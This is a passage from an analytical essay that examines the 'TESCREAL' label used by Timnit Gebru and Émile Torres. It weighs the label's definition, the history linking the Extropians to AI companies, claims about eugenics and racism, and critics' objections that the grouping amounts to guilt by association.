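Some of the gap comes from what each of them counts. In 2023 Torres cited Sam Altman's $180 million for Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to prolong life by rejuvenating the body, and wrote: "This, too, is transhumanism." Brennan's definition of transhumanism would cover this too, since it includes technologies for living indefinitely. But someone can want to stop ageing without wanting a new species. If Torres reaches "nearly everyone" by including people who would like to stop ageing, many of them will not meet Torres's own condition for being a TESCREAList.

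A low figure would weaken Torres's description of a "Silicon Valley worldview" more than Gebru and Torres's explanation of the AGI race, which depends on what founders and funders believe rather than what their engineers believe.

Surveys don't settle the matter. The most obvious ones, the Effective Altruism Survey and the surveys of LessWrong readers, depend on volunteers from inside the movements, so they are a poor guide to the beliefs of tech workers in general. They can help show how many people call themselves both Rationalists and Effective Altruists, but people who use both names can disagree about posthumans. Asking which causes people support doesn't help much either, because someone might rank AI first to prevent the future that Torres describes. Testing Torres's claim with a survey would require asking both people at AI companies and members of the movements whether we ought to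 create posthumans.

### Would "posthumanist" be a better name?

One commenter asked Torres why these people shouldn't be called "posthumanists" if their shared belief is that we ought to create posthumans. It is a real word, some of them already use it, and a stranger could guess roughly what it means. They might object to the name, but they also object to "TESCREAList."

Torres replied that "posthumanist" means something completely different in academic writing, where it usually refers to thinkers who question the special status that Western philosophy gives humans. People have called Torres a "critical posthumanist", partly because Torres opposes the TESCREAL worldview. But Torres agreed with the commenter that "TESCREAL" is a strange word that needs explaining, though perhaps less so as more people use it. Another commenter suggested saying "technological posthumanism" once and "posthumanism"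 after that, which would largely prevent confusion with the academic term.

The same commenter compared the acronym to replacing "utilitarianism" with its inventors' initials, which would be hard to pronounce and would imply that utilitarians had no position worth arguing with. Habryka thinks Gebru and Torres created the term to attack and ridicule particular groups, and that for those groups to adopt it would be like accepting a name from someone who called them "baby killers".

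Torres concedes that it "isn't entirely inaccurate" to call the word a term of abuse, since Torres and Gebru introduced it for people they consider deeply problematic and dangerous. Torres adds that someone can dislike the name and still be a TESCREAList. One commenter replied that you could say the same of any slur.

An insulting name can still pick out a real group, so Habryka's complaint doesn't show that the label is incoherent. But the insult gives people who share the belief a reason to deny that they are TESCREALists, which makes it harder to find out who belongs. Asking "Do you think we ought to create posthumans?" would get more honest answers. Torres's main remaining reason for preferring the acronym is their argument that nobody can explain how the race to build superintelligence began without mentioning all seven ideologies.

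## Does a shared history, including eugenics, justify the label?

Torres's history of the race to superintelligence starts with Max More's Extropians. "Everything else", Torres writes, "is downstream from Extropianism". The evidence is a chain of people who met, worked together and paid one another, and some of its links are much stronger than others.

### From the Extropians to the AI companies

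Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement. The link matters more for Yudkowsky, who joined the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager and founded his institute a few years later. Kurzweil had already published a book of predictions about intelligent machines in 1990. The idea of a machine that designs better machines also predates the Extropians. The statistician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, more than twenty years before the Extropy Institute existed.

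Ben Goertzel employed Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel also popularised Legg's term "AGI" and later worked at Yudkowsky's institute. These jobs are easy to confirm, but it is harder to tell how much of Goertzel's philosophy Legg kept after he left.

The Singularity Summit is better evidence, because through it the movement gave DeepMind both an introduction to an investor and early funding. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started this conference in 2006. Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, spoke there in 2010 and used the occasion to approach Thiel, who became one of the company's first backers. Few investors at the time would have considered a company that aimed to build AGI.

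The link to Effective Altruism is less direct. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, but that doesn't show that the two had a common origin. Torres first says that Effective Altruism emerged from Rationalism, then adds in a footnote that both movements came directly out of transhumanism. As evidence, Torres cites Toby Ord, who wrote an article with Bostrom defending human enhancement and took a job at Bostrom's institute before Effective Altruism began.

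In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog instead traces Effective Altruism to Ord and William MacAskill, and its ideas to Peter Singer, the philosopher who argued that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor. Ord fits both accounts. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty. That project owes much more to Singer than to any transhumanist, while Effective Altruists' interest in AI owes more to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Torres's chain therefore explains the AI side of the movement, which is the side relevant to the AGI race.

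The chain extends to today's AI companies. Torres says Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was an early Effective Altruist and went into AI because of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Religion News Service lists him among the company's early backers and reports that he joined it in 2025.

### Does the story need all seven?

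Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, complains that many journalists know little about the movement's "role in launching" the superintelligence race. The links above are enough to show that it had a role. In the post for sceptics, Torres goes further, saying that an exhaustive explanation of how the race began and why it continues must refer to all seven ideologies. Torres says it is "simply not possible" to explain the race without them and challenges "TESCREAL deniers like Seth Lazar" to do so.

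Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on machine intelligence, told Religion News Service that the account is "highly polemical" and "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". He thinks it has received little serious engagement because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the term is fairly new and its use is growing. Torres also said that whether the account is "polemical" depends on who is reading it, and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful, dangerous and "often racist".

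That answers the complaint about tone but not the one about missing strands. Torres's challenge doesn't answer the second complaint either, because a history that has to include all seven movements could still leave out much of what happened.

The dates are also a problem for the historical argument. DeepMind began in 2010, a year before the Centre for Effective Altruism and seven years before anyone used the word "longtermism". Torres can reply that the race to build AGI includes Anthropic, whose founding is hard to explain without Effective Altruism, and that Bostrom was making longtermist arguments well before the word existed. Including cosmism is harder to defend. Goertzel belongs in the history because he popularised the term "AGI", but he did that before publishing his cosmist manifesto in 2010, so cosmism itself may not belong. Religion News Service describes Sam Altman's expectation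 that people will "merge" with machines as cosmist in style, but Kurzweil, a singularitarian, has long predicted much the same thing.

The word "exhaustive" also makes Torres's claim weaker than it sounds. An exhaustive account of how the First World War began has to mention the driver who took a wrong turn in Sarajevo, but his inclusion is little evidence of how much he contributed. Torres agrees that a deeper history would go back to capitalism, to Francis Bacon's ideas and to what Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron called the "Californian ideology" in 1995. If capitalism is part of the explanation, we still need to work out how much the seven movements add to that explanation.

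### Older research and newer money

The ambition to build a machine that thinks like a person is as old as AI research. Tech Policy Press's *The Myth of AGI* quotes a 1956 report in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, called human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that "AGI" became popular decades later because some researchers thought projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had narrowed the field to single tasks. They used the new term to return to the original goal.

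If Mitchell is right, Goertzel and Legg revived a goal that Minsky's generation already had. Their revival was still important, because somebody had to find people willing to fund the work, but transhumanism can't be the goal's only source.

AI safety also has older roots. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) connects it to control theory problems from the mid-twentieth century. The neural-network methods behind current systems owe a great deal to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, neither of whom, Gebru says, belonged to the bundle. These are plausible examples of the strands Lazar has in mind.

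Commercial competition explains more of the race now than it did in 2010. Tech Policy Press describes a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, reports that much of its pitch to investors depended on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is near. Maréchal calls this typical Silicon Valley hype, but thinks that this hype rests on beliefs that used to be fringe.

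Belief is hard to separate from salesmanship here, because a true believer and a chief executive who needs investors might both write essays that make AGI look inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses such essays by Altman and Amodei. Altman divides history into named ages, with the "Intelligence Age" next. Amodei writes that AI will take humanity faster to where it was already going.

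Evidence from before there was money in AGI is more useful. Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, quotes an essay in which the teenage Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". He wasn't writing for commercial reasons, and Thiel's investment in DeepMind was a long shot. So the movements explain how the race started much better than they explain its present size, since by 2026 a company could join for the money alone.

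### Julian Huxley and the eugenics claim

Gebru and Torres trace the history back past the Extropians to the eugenicists, through Julian Huxley. An essay in Seen & Unseen dates his use of the word "transhumanism" to 1951, six years earlier than the usual date, and quotes a 1962 talk in which he warned that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that its genetic quality was getting worse, and called for new techniques of human reproduction. Evans (2023), in *‘More evolved than you’*, writes that Julian and his brother Aldous believed in a natural hierarchy headed by a genetic aristocracy that included their own family.

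An enthusiastic eugenicist gave transhumanism its name. Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because, in Torres's view, earlier eugenicists only wanted to perfect the human species, while transhumanists want to replace it with something better.

But shared ancestry doesn't distinguish these seven movements from others. Evans places Huxley and today's transhumanists in a long tradition of people who believe that humans can guide their own evolution towards higher beings. The same tradition includes Theosophy, the psychology of Abraham Maslow, the psychedelic counterculture of the 1960s and some forms of deep ecology. Nobody proposes adding Maslow's psychology to the bundle, but it and the others would belong there if descent from this tradition were enough.

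Gebru and Torres also argue that "as a result" of these roots, racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI.

The best-known evidence concerns Bostrom. In 1996 he wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. In a 2002 paper, he listed "dysgenic" pressures among the threats to humanity's future, forty years after Huxley used the same word. He thought human evolution was too slow for these pressures to matter before technology made them irrelevant.

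Evans gives a milder example. After a venture capital conference, Yudkowsky wrote that members of the "Power Elite" were "visibly much smarter than average mortals". The remark is snobbish, but it is not about heredity or race.

The Bostrom email is damning about its author at the time, and it went to a list at the centre of Torres's chain. But a few famous cases don't show that such attitudes are widespread. The phrase "as a result" is harder still to support, because showing that the eugenic roots caused the prejudice would require comparing people in the movement with similar people outside it, such as investors in other industries. If those investors were just as preoccupied with IQ without having read Huxley, his influence would not explain much.

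### Voluntary enhancement and inherited guilt

Transhumanists usually reply that the old eugenics was wrong because states forced it on people. Lakshmanan (2018), in *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism*, discusses three bioethicists who make this distinction, Bostrom, John Harris and Julian Savulescu. They think individuals, not governments, should decide how to use the technology. Lakshmanan objects that they also think people have obligations in the matter. Savulescu, for example, has argued that parents who can choose between possible children should select the one likely to have the best life. Someone can believe this and still oppose forcing anybody to do it. But if most parents came to feel such a duty, others might blame those who had a disabled child anyway.

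A reader commenting on *Against TESCREALISM* asked what was wrong with "positive, voluntaryist eugenics anyway". Torres notes that some people embrace the word "eugenics". Since they accept the name, the argument with them is about whether this kind of eugenics is bad.

The appeal to choice works reasonably well for gene therapy but much less well for AGI. If a few companies build something that replaces everyone, nobody else will have chosen it. But that is an objection to the companies acting without people's consent, and it doesn't depend on any connection to Huxley.

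Critics such as Sennesh and Hughes also point to transhumanism's left-wing strands, and Bentham's Bulldog adds that 72 per cent of Effective Altruists place themselves on the left or centre left. This evidence is a good answer to people who treat "TESCREAL" as another name for Silicon Valley's far right, and Torres has called the commentator Richard Hanania's term "Tech Right" a synonym for TESCREAL. But it does little to rebut the charge of eugenics, because first-wave eugenics also had many supporters on the left, including H. G. Wells.

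Critics most often reply that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Bentham's Bulldog accuses Torres of treating eugenics like a virus that spreads from one movement to any other that mixes with it. By that logic, the blogger argues, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist too. The blogger also asks whether we should discard the ideas of the influential political philosopher John Rawls because he supported a form of eugenics.

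Bristow and colleagues make the point more gently. They write that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together", and that a field with objectionable origins can develop in valuable directions. They borrow Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is general, and a conception, which is one detailed version of it. Nearly everyone can accept the concept of preventing harm from AI, even if they reject the conception in which AGI fulfils humanity's destiny.

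Gebru and Torres can answer that they criticise these movements for their members' current beliefs as well as their origins. This is a fair defence, but it also makes the ancestry less important, since racism would be just as objectionable in a movement whose founders held no such views.

### The eugenics claim in research on AI safety

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro apply the genealogy to a whole research field in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that AI safety ignores anti-Blackness because of the field's intellectual roots. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook research on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none mentioned Black or African-diaspora communities.

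Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this follows from how they sorted the papers. Their definitions put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem, so papers about race tended not to be classified as safety. A better test is their check of the vocabulary in 254 papers that focused on race, however these were classified. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

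So safety researchers rarely write about racial harm, but this does not show that eugenics is the reason. Silva and Oduro did not look for race in papers on general machine learning, which may mention it just as rarely, or check whether the safety researchers had any connection with the seven movements. They also found, to their surprise, that only 28 of the safety papers dealt with scheming AI, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or methods of control. Most were about interpreting, attacking or training models. If apocalyptic beliefs shaped the field as strongly as Gebru and Torres's history suggests, one would expect more papers about catastrophe.

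*Whose Safety?* also quotes Hinton as saying that digital intelligence replacing us is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Gebru places Hinton outside the bundle, so people evidently reach that view without it. Silva and Oduro's more practical evidence doesn't depend on the genealogy. They cite research showing that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training, harm speakers of African American English, which engineers ought to fix regardless of who influenced them.

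### Can you draw a set to discredit anything?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the acronym relies on a familiar kind of bad argument. Opponents of democracy sometimes group it with fascism and communism as "Demotism", because all three claim to rule in the name of the people, and then hold the crimes of the other two against democracy. A critic can discredit almost anything this way by choosing what to group it with. The blogger's main example is an article by the writer Dave Troy, who associated TESCREAL with Vladimir Putin's agenda, partly because of Russian Cosmism. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't know any Effective Altruists who support Putin.

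Troy's article shows how people can misuse the label, but Gebru and Torres did not choose the seven movements arbitrarily. Other writers have independently noticed something similar. According to Torres, the astrophysicist Adam Becker wrote about an "ideology of technological salvation" among investors and executives before he came across Gebru and Torres's work. Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". Their agreement suggests that Silicon Valley has a recognisable worldview, though it doesn't show that one needs seven movements to describe it.

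The complaint about guilt by association is fairer. Thiel's early funding of DeepMind matters in a causal history because the company needed the money. But Torres also held it against Luke Muehlhauser that he had worked for an organisation Thiel supported. Bentham's Bulldog replies that you would learn nothing about the Red Cross's staff from a donation by Thiel.

Gebru has made similar inferences. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a tweet in which she said Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. Researchers cite people for many reasons, so a citation doesn't show whether Bengio thinks we ought to create posthumans, which is Torres's own condition for membership.

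Torres partly accepts that "TESCREAL" is a term of abuse, and the abuse includes a charge of racism. Some people have adopted the name anyway, including a group on Twitter who call themselves "LGBTESCREAL". Torres suggests that others avoid it because using it means citing two critics whom they consider "woke". That may be true of some of them, but a simpler reason is that Torres's post uses the word for both posthuman beliefs and racism, so someone who does want to create posthumans may refuse the name to avoid being called a racist. One commenter pointed out that the post has plenty of sources for the beliefs and none for the racism, although the joint paper does make a case about racism.
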